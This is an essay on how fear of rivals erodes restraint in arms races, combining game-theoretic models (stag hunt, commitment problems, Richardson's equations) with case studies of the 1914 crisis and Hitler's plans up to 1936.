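# How fear of rivals erodes restraint in races for powerful technology

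## How fear of a rival weakens restraint: the basic ideas

A security dilemma arises when the steps one side takes to be safer make another side less safe. Political scientists use the idea to explain why states that want only to survive still arm against one another, and sometimes fight. It applies to any groups that have reason to fear each other and no higher authority to keep the peace. This fear weakens restraint, which means not doing something that would add to one's power or speed, such as building a weapon, skipping a safety test or attacking first. A group that believes its rivals will destroy it unless it becomes strong enough may drop precautions and promises it would otherwise keep.

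In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) describes a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave quietly, and the householder would rather let him. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder wants to shoot, or because he thinks the householder suspects him of wanting to, and so on. Each man therefore has a reason to shoot, even though neither wants a death. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He noted that business partners are in the same position when each could run off with the joint assets and each knows that the other has thought of it.

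### Why seeking safety alarms others

Herz (1950) introduced the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Herz described groups that live side by side without belonging to any higher unity. Each worries that the others may attack, dominate or annihilate it, so it acquires power to protect itself. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, the accumulation of power has no natural stopping point. The historian Herbert Butterfield had a very similar idea at about the same time. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), he saw no prospect of leaders ever overcoming their mutual suspicion.

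Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, examined when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. He pointed out that a person can put bars on the windows or move to a safer neighbourhood without threatening anyone but criminals. States have few ways to protect themselves that are as harmless to others. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that large could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British intended.

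States also make the problem worse by misreading each other. A state that knows its own arms are defensive tends to assume that everyone else knows it too, so when a neighbour objects, the objection looks like proof of bad intentions. Jervis's example is a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, in which neither Secretary of State Dean Acheson nor Senator Tom Connally allowed for a country that had no bad intentions but was still frightened. Acheson said that any nation that felt the treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when no one pursues. Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need to worry about.

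### Two games that look alike from outside

Jervis borrowed his basic model from Rousseau. A group of hunters surrounds a stag. If they all stay at their posts, they all eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. In this game, called the stag hunt, each side prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome but will restrain itself only if it trusts the other to do the same. In the table below, higher numbers mean better outcomes, and side A's number comes first in each cell.

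| Stag hunt | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma swaps the 3s and the 4s.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Trust doesn't help if they play only once, because a side that was certain of its rival's restraint would have even more to gain by exploiting it. Jervis noted that if they play indefinitely, mutual restraint becomes possible and one can analyse the game much like a stag hunt.

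Two rivals that are racing look the same in either game, and a government can also mistake one game for the other by overlooking a possible outcome. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. It ranked the cases in which only Britain built, only Russia built, and both built, and concluded that Britain should build. As Jervis observed, it never mentioned the possibility that neither would. Without the top-left cell, in which neither side races, the two tables above are the same and both favor racing.

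### How much trust restraint requires

In the stag hunt, each side's better choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back, a probability we can call $p$. Restraint is worth $4p + 1(1-p)$ on average, and racing is worth $3p + 2(1-p)$. The two are equal at $p = 1/2$, so restraint is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back.

Now suppose that a side which restrains itself alone does not merely lose ground but perishes, and put −10 in place of the 1. Restraint is then worth $4p - 10(1-p)$, while the value of racing has not changed. The threshold rises to 12/13, or about 92%. The numbers are illustrative, but the way they move is general:

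$$p^* = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

where $L$ is what a side loses by restraining itself when the other races (2 − 1 in the first case, 2 + 10 in the second) and $G$ is what it gains by restraint rather than racing when the other holds back (4 − 3 in both).

The rival in this example has not become any more hostile. A side that thinks its rival 80% likely to hold back will restrain itself in the first case and race in the second. If both sides reason this way, two groups that would each rather have had restraint end up with 2 apiece instead of 4. This is the arithmetic behind Jervis's claim that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. His own illustration is a hunter who will starve if he does not eat that day. Such a man is likely to go after the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. (Later models of technology races have a term,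 enmity, for how bad a rival's success would be.)

A side that can survive a betrayal can wait to see what the other does before responding. Jervis compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could stop an aggressor after it had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and discontented groups within, and could not safely wait that long, so its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to interfere in other states' internal affairs.

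In the formula, raising the value of mutual restraint lowers the threshold, but only gradually. With destruction at −10, that value would have to rise from 4 to 15 to bring the threshold back down to 50%. Inspection raises $p$ directly. Jervis also recommended breaking one large transaction into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word and loses little if it has not.

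Schelling found that the endless "he thinks that I think" adds no danger of its own when both players know the chance of an irrational or mistaken attack, a less gloomy result than his picture suggests. He gave the two players payoffs of 1 for no attack, 0.5 for a successful surprise, 0 if both attack and −0.5 for the victim of a surprise. These are the numbers in the first stag-hunt table with 2 subtracted from each and the result halved. He then gave each player a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. At 20% each, holding fire is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold fire. At 80% each, holding fire is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The threshold is 50%, and further layers of suspicion don't change it. When both players can see that the known danger is too small to justify attacking, neither has a reason to fear an attack in self-defence.

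When two armed men face each other, the danger multiplies if fright makes each more likely to shoot and the sight of the other's fright adds to his own. Schelling found a mechanical version of this in military warning systems. An army that wants to miss fewer real attacks must accept more false alarms. When danger seems to rise, it accepts weaker evidence that an attack has begun. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then lowers its own standard of evidence. Both would be safer with less sensitive systems, but neither can observe the rule the other will use to decide in an emergency. Schelling suggested that the richer side might do well to pay for a better warning system for the poorer one.

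Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, doubts that the stag hunt explains much about war. He argues that if two states both prefer peace and only need to coordinate, they can talk. That seems right when coordination is the only problem, but less convincing when neither side knows which of the two games the other is playing. Even in the stag hunt, a side that intends to race would rather have its rival hold back (3 instead of 2), so it also has a reason to promise restraint, and the listener learns little from the promise alone. Andrew Kydd later took up this difficulty in a model of reassurance, where he looks for gestures that an exploiter would lose too much by making.

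### When attack is easier than defence

Jervis named two variables that make the dilemma worse or better. One is whether attack has the advantage over defence, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. The other is whether anyone can tell offensive arms from defensive ones.

Attack can have the advantage over defence in two ways. If it takes more than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of offence, each side must outspend the other, and an arms race follows. If the side that attacks first with its existing forces does better, a crisis becomes dangerous even when neither side is building weapons. Where defence has the advantage, a side that fears attack fortifies its position and waits, and both sides can do this at once without alarming each other.

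When defensive weapons are easy to tell from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without threatening others, and its choice of weapons is some evidence of what it wants. The worst case is when attackers have the advantage and weapons could serve either purpose. Jervis wrote that states content with what they have must then act like aggressors. A secure second strike, the ability to retaliate even after being attacked first, removes much of the pressure because a state that has one gains little by hurrying.

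Fearon distinguishes two meanings of "offensive advantage". It can mean that the attacker is more likely to win, which makes peace harder to keep. It can also mean that wars more often end in total victory or total defeat rather than stalemate. States that care above all about survival may then find war a less attractive gamble, making it less likely.

### Frightened rivals and ambitious ones

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides want only safety. In the spiral model, this is the normal case. Hostility grows because the two sides misread each other's defensive steps, and the cure is reassurance. In the deterrence model, conflict arises when the restraint of others encourages a side that wants to expand, and the cure is firmness. Either cure makes things worse when applied to the wrong rival. Jervis, who did most to explain the spiral, also made clear the opposite error of reassuring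 a rival that wants to expand. British leaders in the 1930s had drawn their lessons from the First World War and treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, a policy that would have suited a Germany that wanted only safety.

An ambitious rival also changes the behaviour of an unambitious side. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, points out that a state that wants only security may see expansion as a way to protect itself once it faces a greedy opponent. Its preferences then shift from those of a stag hunt to those of a prisoner's dilemma. Randall Schweller goes further and argues that there is no security dilemma where a greedy state exists, but Glaser disagrees. Glaser also criticises the common habit of assuming the worst when a rival's motives are unclear, because uncertainty gives no reason to revise an estimate of those motives in either direction.

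An arms build-up is consistent with both models, so it doesn't show which one applies. A better test is how a rival responds to a concession. A frightened rival should ease off, while an ambitious one should ask for more. Another test is whether the rival will accept an arrangement that protects it but leaves it unable to attack. Records of what leaders said in private, where they survive, are better still. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, offers a further test, which is whether a settlement gets closer as the two sides learn about each other. It should if the problem is misunderstanding. But in 1939, British leaders became less willing to accommodate Hitler as they grew more certain of what he wanted.

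None of these tests is conclusive. A frightened rival may see a concession as a trick, and an ambitious one may accept it politely and keep quiet until it is ready. A government can also be both greedy and afraid.

### Striking first, and promises nobody can keep

A preemptive attack is made because the other side seems about to strike, while a preventive attack is made now because the other side will be stronger later. Jervis quotes Bismarck calling preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death", though Bismarck also said that no government that thought war inevitable would let the enemy choose when to start it.

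Fear alone does not quite explain either kind of attack. Fearon argues that because war destroys things, there should always be some division of whatever is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason he gives for their failure to agree on it is the commitment problem, in which a side that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength. This problem can lead to war even when each side knows exactly what the other wants and neither is especially greedy.

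For preemptive attack, Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and each prefers living in peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff they cannot trust a truce, and the prospect of future dealings does not help, since the loser will not be there for them. Among states the condition is

$$p_f - p_s > c_A + c_B$$

where $p_f$ is side A's chance of winning if it attacks first, $p_s$ its chance if it is the one defending, and the $c$'s are the two sides' costs of war as shares of the prize. If striking first wins 70% of the time and defending 40%, to take illustrative figures, then no peaceful division is safe from a surprise attack unless the combined costs of war come to at least 30% of what is at stake. Fearon thinks the pure case rare. More often, he suspects, an advantage to the first striker narrows the range of workable bargains and so makes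 other quarrels harder to settle.

For preventive attack, he lets the rising side's chance of winning go from $p_1$ today to $p_2$ tomorrow and stay there. The declining side does better to attack today if

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2$$

where $\delta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much it values the next period relative to the present one, and $c_B$ is now its cost of war in the same units as the prize. An illustrative case shows how the condition works. Let the prize be worth 1 in every period, let $\delta$ be 0.9, so that the whole stream of prizes is worth 10, and let war cost the declining side 2.

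Suppose the rising side's chance of winning a war is about to go from 40% to 70%. If the declining side fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4, which is a 60% chance of a prize worth 10 over all periods, minus 2 in losses from fighting. The most the rising side can offer for peace is all of today's prize. From tomorrow, it will use its new strength to take nine-tenths of the prize in each period. Peace is therefore worth only 1.9 to the declining side, so it attacks. If the rising side's chance of winning goes only from 40% to 45%, peace is worth 4.15 and there is no war.

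The declining side in this model attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown, not because it fears an invasion. Concessions cannot fix the problem, because the rival would have to make the ones that matter later, when it will have no reason to. Fearon does see a way out. The rising side may give away or limit some of its new strength, since it would lose less that way than by being attacked. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory let others gain some too, as an example of this.

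Powell showed that preventive and preemptive attacks share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. In a preventive attack, the shift comes from growth. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that, in Powell's argument, the shift in a preemptive attack comes from the first move itself, because a side that doesn't strike lets the advantage pass to its opponent. Slow or small shifts leave room for bargains. Powell also describes a separate reason for war, which is that a state may find that arming forever to deter an attack would cost more than one attempt to remove the threat.

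### When a staged plan collapses

In a staged plan, an actor tries to gain power in steps, each intended to make the next one safe. The aim may be a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let the actor impose its will on all rivals. The plan is a kind of restraint while it lasts, because the actor delays the most dangerous act until it is strong enough to survive that act or do without it.

Suppose that acting now succeeds half the time, and that waiting succeeds 90% of the time unless the rival strikes first, in which case waiting fails. If the planner puts the chance of a first strike by the rival at $q$, waiting succeeds with probability $0.9(1-q)$. This falls below 0.5 once $q$ passes 4/9, or about 44%. A planner that cares only about success will therefore wait if it puts $q$ at 40% but act now if it puts $q$ at 45%, even though acting fails half the time. The decision depends on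 the planner's belief about $q$, which may be mistaken.

Each added stage makes such a plan riskier. If the rival has a 10% chance of striking at each stage, the total risk is 41% over five stages and 47% over six. With these numbers, the sixth stage is enough to make the planner abandon the whole plan. Schelling found the same pattern when he let his two players move in turn. Nobody attacks unless the accumulated danger crosses the threshold, in which case whoever has the first turn attacks at once.

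A staged plan that others can see also raises $q$. The rival sees a side that intends to become much stronger and cannot credibly promise restraint afterwards, which is Fearon's condition for preventive attack. The rival can also repeat the planner's calculation, see how close the planner is to jumping, and become more inclined to jump first.

This calculation omits several factors, most of which favour waiting. If winning by attack would ruin a fifth of the prize, attacking now is worth only 0.4 and the threshold for attacking rises to 56%. If, instead, the planner still had a 30% chance of success after absorbing a first strike, the original threshold would rise to 67%. A settlement worth a certain 0.6 would be better than attacking, and better than waiting once $q$ passed one third, so fear would push the planner towards a bargain. But the planner has to believe that the rival will keep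 to the terms, and a commitment problem may rule out a settlement.

To see which of these mechanisms was at work in an actual rivalry, we have to ask four questions. What did each side fear? Was the fear correct, given what the rival intended and could do? What restraint did the frightened side give up, and what did it keep? If anyone had a staged plan, did it hold?

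## 1914: an arms race and war plans without intermediate steps

In August 1914, Germany and Austria-Hungary went to war with Russia, France and Britain. The German navy had spent the previous sixteen years on a staged plan to become too strong for Britain to attack, which failed without any fighting. The German army planned to call up its troops and invade Belgium in a single operation, with no intermediate steps. That plan helped turn a Balkan quarrel into a general war within about a week.

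### A fleet meant to deter Britain

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, head of Germany's Imperial Naval Office, wanted two German capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones. The navy bills of 1898 and 1900 were meant to create this fleet, according to Bönker (2015) in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*. The fleet was supposed to have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, but Tirpitz hoped to use it to pressure Britain, which he thought would accept Germany as an equal world empire rather than risk its own navy.

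GHDI's *The "Risk Fleet"*, a translated draft memo from Tirpitz's office dated February 1900, gives the reasoning. Germany could not cut off trade to Britain, which had too many ships and overseas bases. But Britain had no army able to protect the country if its home fleet lost a battle. The new bill would increase the German battle fleet from one third of British strength to two thirds, and Britain would not dare to fight it. The memo also covers the objection that Britain could build more ships. Britain would need nearly three times the tonnage of the whole German fleet under the 1898 law to replace its old ships by 1920, and it already had trouble finding sailors.

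For some years, however, the fleet would be big enough to alarm Britain but too small to deter it. Tirpitz called this period the danger zone. Germans remembered 1807, when Britain attacked Copenhagen to keep the Danish fleet out of French hands. Chancellor Bülow asked Tirpitz whether Britain might destroy the German navy before it became too strong. His question was about the risk $q$ in the earlier arithmetic of staged plans, the chance that the rival strikes while the planner is still waiting.

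Until well after 1906, British planners worried more about France and Russia than about Germany. Britain's agreements with the two countries and Japan's destruction of the Russian fleet eventually left Germany as the main concern. Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the British battleship *Dreadnought* of 1906 made all earlier designs obsolete and so wiped out Britain's existing lead. Germany planned three large ships of the new type a year in its 1906 bill and four a year in its 1908 bill. By 1909, the British suspected Germany of building faster than it admitted, and the Germans feared an imminent British attack.

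The British fear was closer to the truth, since Tirpitz did mean to threaten the fleet on which Britain's safety depended, even if he hoped never to fight it. The German fear of a British strike was reasonable, and Admiral Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, used it to put pressure on Germany. But it proved wrong. Britain had little reason to strike, because battleships take years to build and it could answer each German programme with a larger one. It raised taxes to do so. By August 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction and Germany had 26, or 58% of the British number instead of the planned 67%. The plan had gone even worse diplomatically. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* notes that Germany won no concessions from Britain and encouraged it to settle its quarrels with France and Russia.

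Neither Britain nor Germany gave up building warships to get an agreement. Britain's war secretary, Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912, but Tirpitz blocked any compromise, and Britain wanted a cheaper race only if it kept a clear lead. Germany's naval plan ended because the government struggled to raise money for more ships and a growing number of critics wanted to put the army first. Even then, Bönker writes, the navy's leaders would not admit defeat. He thinks losing the naval race added to a panic among German elites about their country's place in the world, but he does not think the race caused the decision for war in 1914.

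### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the war, tried to describe arms races mathematically. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out his two equations:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g$$

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

$x$ and $y$ are the two sides' levels of arms, and the left-hand terms are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients $k$ and $l$ measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, and $a$ and $b$ measure how much the cost and fatigue of keeping its own arms slow its buildup. The constants $g$ and $h$ represent grievances, which lead a side to build arms even when its neighbour has none. They are negative for a side that is content.

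If $ab > kl$, the two sides settle at fixed levels. With $k = l = 0.5$, $a = b = g = h = 1$ and time measured in years, $ab$ is 1 and $kl$ is 0.25, and both sides settle at 2, because 0.5 × 2 − 2 + 1 = 0. If both start from zero, each reaches 1.3 after two years and 1.9 after six.

If $ab < kl$, there is no stable balance. If $k$ and $l$ rise to 1.5 and everything else stays the same, including the starting levels, each side has 3.4 after two years and 38 after six, and the growth never stops.

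A runaway race does not require grievances. If $k$ and $l$ stay at 1.5 but $g$ and $h$ are −1, both sides are content. The balance point is again 2, but any small push upsets it. Two sides that start at 1.9 disarm completely in about six years, while two that start at 2.1 reach 4 in the same time and keep rising. Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Richardson's view that much of what people blame as aggressive intention is really defensiveness. In his notation, they mistake a large $k$ for a large $g$.

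Richardson also tried a version in which each side reacts only to the gap between the other's arms and its own. This version always settles down. He concluded that such rivalry could not by itself explain arms races, though he had no doubt that it had some effect.

To test the original equations, he added up the defence budgets of the two continental alliances, in millions of pounds.

| | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
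|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Russia | 115.3 | 119.4 | 127.8 | 145.0 | 166.7 |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 83.9 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 93.7 | 122.3 |
| Total | 199.2 | 204.8 | 214.9 | 238.7 | 289.0 |

He treated trade between the alliances as cooperation, to be subtracted from the threat, and assumed that it stayed constant. He also assumed that both sides had the same coefficients. Adding the two equations then gives a straight line, and the one that best fits the budgets is roughly

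$$\frac{dT}{dt} = 0.73\,(T - 195)$$

where $T$ is the total of both alliances' budgets. Applied to the midpoint of each pair of years, it gives increases of 5.1, 10.8, 23.2 and 50.3. The actual increases were 5.6, 10.1, 23.8 and 50.3. Richardson's interpretation was that goodwill between the alliances would just have covered £195 million of arms spending. They spent £199 million in 1909, and the race began.

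Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) reprints a passage in which Richardson says he had been incredulous about so good a fit, though he could find no simple mistake. His doubt is reasonable, because the line has two adjustable numbers and only four points to match. More seriously, any total that combines a fixed amount with a part growing at a steady percentage would produce the same straight line, whatever caused the growth. Smith notes that military industries at home, or a shared response to a third country, could cause such growth without either side reacting to the other.

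Adding the budgets together also hides which country reacted to which. German spending fell slightly between 1909 and 1911, from £63.1 million to £62.5 million, while French and Russian spending rose. In 1913, German spending jumped from £68.2 million to £95.4 million, accounting for more than half of that year's total increase. This might have been a delayed reaction to Russia, but the combined total cannot show whether it was. Britain is not in the table, so the fit is no evidence about the naval race.

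Other cases give the equations little support. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries that scholars commonly describe as arms racers and found that in most of them neither side's spending depended on the other's. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) tested the equations on the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, and the data contradicted one of their main predictions. The equations are still useful for showing how two defensive sides could keep driving up each other's arms spending, but the 1909–1913 figures do not show that this happened.

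Richardson said that his arms race equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Europe's leaders did deliberate in July 1914, but much of their discussion was about how little time they had.

### The crisis of July 1914

German leaders expected their position to worsen. Russia had begun a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by 40% over four years and was building railways in Poland that would carry troops to the German border faster. The Germans expected Russia to be ready for war in 1916 or 1917. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, argues that Germany helped cause this threat, because its army expansion after 1912 provoked the larger Russian and French expansions that then frightened German leaders.

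General Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, told a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". According to Foreign Secretary Jagow's later account, Moltke asked him in May 1914 to pursue a policy that would provoke a war soon, while Germany could still win. Jagow wrote in July that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not back away from a conflict if one arose.

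The assassination of the heir to the Austrian throne at Sarajevo on 28 June offered one. A war that began in the Balkans would bring in Austria-Hungary on Germany's side, and German leaders hoped that it might keep Britain out. With German encouragement, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July. The crisis then went through these steps:

- On 25–26 July, Russia secretly began preliminary preparations.
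- On 28 July, Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.
- On 29 July, Russia ordered a partial mobilisation, against Austria-Hungary alone. Mobilisation meant calling up reservists and moving them to the frontier by train.
- On 30 July, at 6 p.m., Russia ordered general mobilisation, which included its border with Germany.
- On 31 July, Germany received reliable confirmation shortly before noon and ordered its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m.
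- On 1 August, Germany mobilised and sent troops into Luxembourg.

The Russian government wanted a partial mobilisation as a warning to Austria-Hungary. After announcing it, ministers learned from their generals that the army had no plan for one. Improvising a plan, the generals said, would disrupt the railway timetables and make a later general mobilisation impossible. The civilians had to choose between general mobilisation and backing down. Van Evera suspects that the generals exaggerated the difficulty to prevent a partial mobilisation, which they thought dangerous.

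The generals had reason to think so. They knew Germans were talking openly of preventive war, and General Yanushkevich, the Russian chief of staff, later explained that leaving the German border uncovered might have been disastrous. Foreign Minister Sazonov feared that Germany could secretly call up much of its army by sending personal notices to reservists. He also seems to have thought that Russia could mobilise without Germany immediately finding out, although the order was displayed on red posters in the streets.

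Leaders in every capital believed a day or two mattered. The French commander, Joffre, told the cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day of delay. Van Evera calculates from the record that governments detected most secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond within a day or two, so a state could gain at most two to four days by going first.

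### Why nothing came between mobilising and attacking

The German war plan did not allow the army to mobilise and then wait at the frontier while diplomats talked, though a mobilised army can in principle do so. General von Schlieffen had designed the plan, which Moltke inherited, for a war against France and Russia together. Germany had fewer men than its enemies but could mobilise faster, so it planned to defeat France in a few weeks by going through Belgium, and then turn on Russia. If the army waited after mobilising, it would lose the head start on which the plan depended.

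The route through Belgium made the timing even tighter. It ran through Liège, a fortified city with a railway junction, bridges and tunnels that the German army needed intact. Moltke wrote before the war that he could take Liège only by surprise, before the Belgians had fortified the gaps between its forts. Any German mobilisation would prompt the Belgians to start this work, so special German units had orders to attack as soon as mobilisation began. The army kept the Liège operation so secret that Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg and Tirpitz did not know of it, and the Kaiser may not have known either.

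In the earlier arithmetic, waiting fails only if the rival strikes first. For the German army in 1914, waiting would fail if Russia and Belgium simply finished their own preparations, which they would have done even if they wanted only safety. A Russian promise of peace could not have given Germany an extra week unless Russia also stopped mobilising.

On 1 August, a report from London gave the Kaiser hope that France might stay out of the war. He asked Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that it was impossible, because nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men, and the result would be a disorganised mob without supplies. The report soon proved to be a misunderstanding, and the attack in the west went ahead. Moltke probably exaggerated, as Van Evera notes that many observers believe. But the plan's designers had decided years earlier that a war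 in the east alone would never be prudent, so when the Kaiser wanted one, the army had no plan ready for it. (American nuclear planners later gave their own leaders a war plan with a single option.)

### Did the generals overrate attack?

Van Evera blames much of this on what he calls the cult of the offensive, a belief among European armies and publics that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had in fact strengthened defenders. Ferdinand Foch, a leading French general, used a calculation to argue that better rifles favoured the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute. If each fires ten times a minute, the margin is 10,000. Foch did not account for defenders firing from trenches at attackers crossing open ground.

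Van Evera argues that if everyone had known how strong defence was, a delay of two or four days would not have mattered much, and Germany would have had less to fear from a larger Russian army. Germany could have kept the plan of Moltke's uncle, an earlier chief of staff, to defend in the west and make a limited attack in the east. Jack Snyder, writing at the same time, looked to the armies themselves to explain the belief in attack. He argued that offensive plans brought officers prestige and independence from civilians, and were easier to draw up than plans that depended on the enemy's moves.

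Scott Sagan replied in 1986 that the offensive plans followed from alliances. France had to be able to attack Germany to help Russia, Russia had to be able to attack to help Serbia, and Germany had to be able to protect Austria-Hungary. An army that could only defend its own border would have left its ally to be beaten alone. Sagan also thought the Schlieffen plan came so close to success that it looks foolish only in hindsight, and that a clear British threat early in July would probably have deterred Germany.

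Sagan's point about alliances seems right, and it means that better information about machine guns could have helped only to a limited extent. Even if France had been confident in its defences, it would still have had to worry about Russia's defeat. Sagan explains why the powers wanted plans of attack, but that does not quite explain why a German attack had to start within hours of mobilisation. The belief that a brief head start could decide the war still seems necessary to explain the timing.

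Historians also disagree about whether political leaders understood what mobilisation would lead to. If they did not, the war was partly an accident caused by mobilisation timetables. Marc Trachtenberg argues that they did understand, and that the Russians ordered general mobilisation because they had concluded that war was coming anyway. There is good evidence for his view. Jagow had told the Russians plainly on 29 July that Germany would answer even a partial mobilisation with its own, and Yanushkevich said afterwards that he and his colleagues had known war was inevitable. Still, Bethmann Hollweg knew that mobilisation meant war but did not know that it meant an attack on Liège within days.

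### Fear and ambition in Berlin

Historians have argued about German motives for a century. Fritz Fischer, whose work in the 1960s transformed the debate, held that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe and took the July crisis as their chance. Lieber, in *The New History of World War I*, agrees about that aim and argues that they provoked the war knowing it would almost certainly be long and bloody, rather than out of fear that their enemies would move first. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads responsibility much more widely, among several governments that took risks without seeing how their moves looked to the others.

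If Lieber is right that German leaders did not expect a short war, the cult of the offensive explains little on the German side. Van Evera cites several statements that suggest otherwise. A Bavarian diplomat in Berlin reported during the crisis that the General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks. The Kaiser told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell, though rulers often say such things to troops leaving for war.

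Lieber's argument is much stronger against preemption than against prevention, because Moltke's prewar statements are about how strong Russia would be in a few years. Those statements are better evidence than Bethmann Hollweg's wartime remark that it had been "in a certain sense" a preventive war, because by then he had a policy to excuse. Fear of decline doesn't rule out ambition, either. Van Evera thinks that German leaders probably preferred a war against France and Russia alone to continued peace, and continued peace to a war that also included Britain. A greedy government might have ranked the outcomes that way, but so might one that wanted only safety and thought Russia would crush it later.

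Germany was right that Russia was growing stronger, but it had much weaker grounds for its fears about Russia's intentions. In 1910, Kiderlen-Wächter, who then ran the German Foreign Office, privately admitted that nobody would start a war if Germany did not. He was speaking of France and Britain, before the Russian programme began, so his remark is not proof of what Russia would have done in 1917. The Russians were largely right to fear that Germany would use a Balkan war to attack them.

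The 1914 case is also weaker evidence for the security dilemma than it looks, because Jervis and other theorists drew heavily on it in developing the theory. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, warn against testing a theory on a case that helped to form it.

### What restraint remained

Some restraint survived until the last days. France held back full mobilisation until Germany had sent ultimatums to Russia and France. Bethmann Hollweg tried to calm the crisis after 29 July, when he realised that Britain would probably fight. But Germany and Austria-Hungary had already given up the restraint that might have made his effort work. They had planned to crush Serbia quickly and present the other powers with a fait accompli. Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July partly to prevent mediation, which left Germany little warning of how Russia would respond.

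The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, wanted to restrain Russia but could not think what to ask for, because Russia only had plans for attack. If it had had a plan to defend its own border, he could have urged it to mobilise that far and no further. Instead, he could either ask Russia to remain unprepared while Germany grew readier, or accept preparations that Germany was bound to see as a threat. Grey later wrote that he did not think Russian mobilisation an unreasonable precaution.

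## Hitler's staged plan and its collapse, 1933–1941

Adolf Hitler came to power in January 1933 convinced that Germany would perish unless it conquered new land. German leaders in 1914 had feared a Russian army that really was growing, but Hitler's deepest fear was of an imaginary Jewish conspiracy to rule the world. He saw it at work in real states, first the Soviet Union and later the United States. He meant to defeat his opponents one at a time, but by the end of 1941 he was fighting Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all at once.

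### The danger Hitler described

Hitler dictated a second book in the summer of 1928, after the Nazis had done badly in an election, but never published it. Gerhard Weinberg, the historian who identified the typescript thirty years later, writes in HistoryNet that Hitler wanted vast areas of farmland in the east, which Germany could take once it had defeated the Western powers. Hitler also thought a later war against the United States was essential and inevitable. In Yad Vashem's *Extracts From Hitler's Zweites Buch (Second Book)*, he claimed that Jews had incited the First World War, used Bolshevism to murder Russia's educated classes, and were now trying to do the same in Germany. This was a fantasy, as Europe's Jews had no state, army or common plan.

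By 1936 he was making a similar claim about the Red Army. In a secret memorandum, translated in German History in Documents and Images as *Hitler's Confidential Memo on Autarky (August 1936)*, he argued that Soviet strength was rising every year and that a Bolshevik victory would mean the annihilation of the German people. Against this danger, he wrote, "all other considerations must recede into the background as being completely irrelevant", including the cost of synthetic rubber and the objections of industry. He also asked for the death penalty for economic sabotage and a law making all Jews liable for any harm a single Jew did to the economy. He gave the army and the economy four years to be ready for war.

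Hitler may have exaggerated the danger to win an argument. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, said in a 1945 statement held by the Mazal Library that Hitler wrote the memorandum because the Economics Ministry and German business were resisting his large-scale plans. Hitler also gave a motive other than defence in the memorandum, writing that the lasting answer to Germany's shortages of food and raw materials was more living space.

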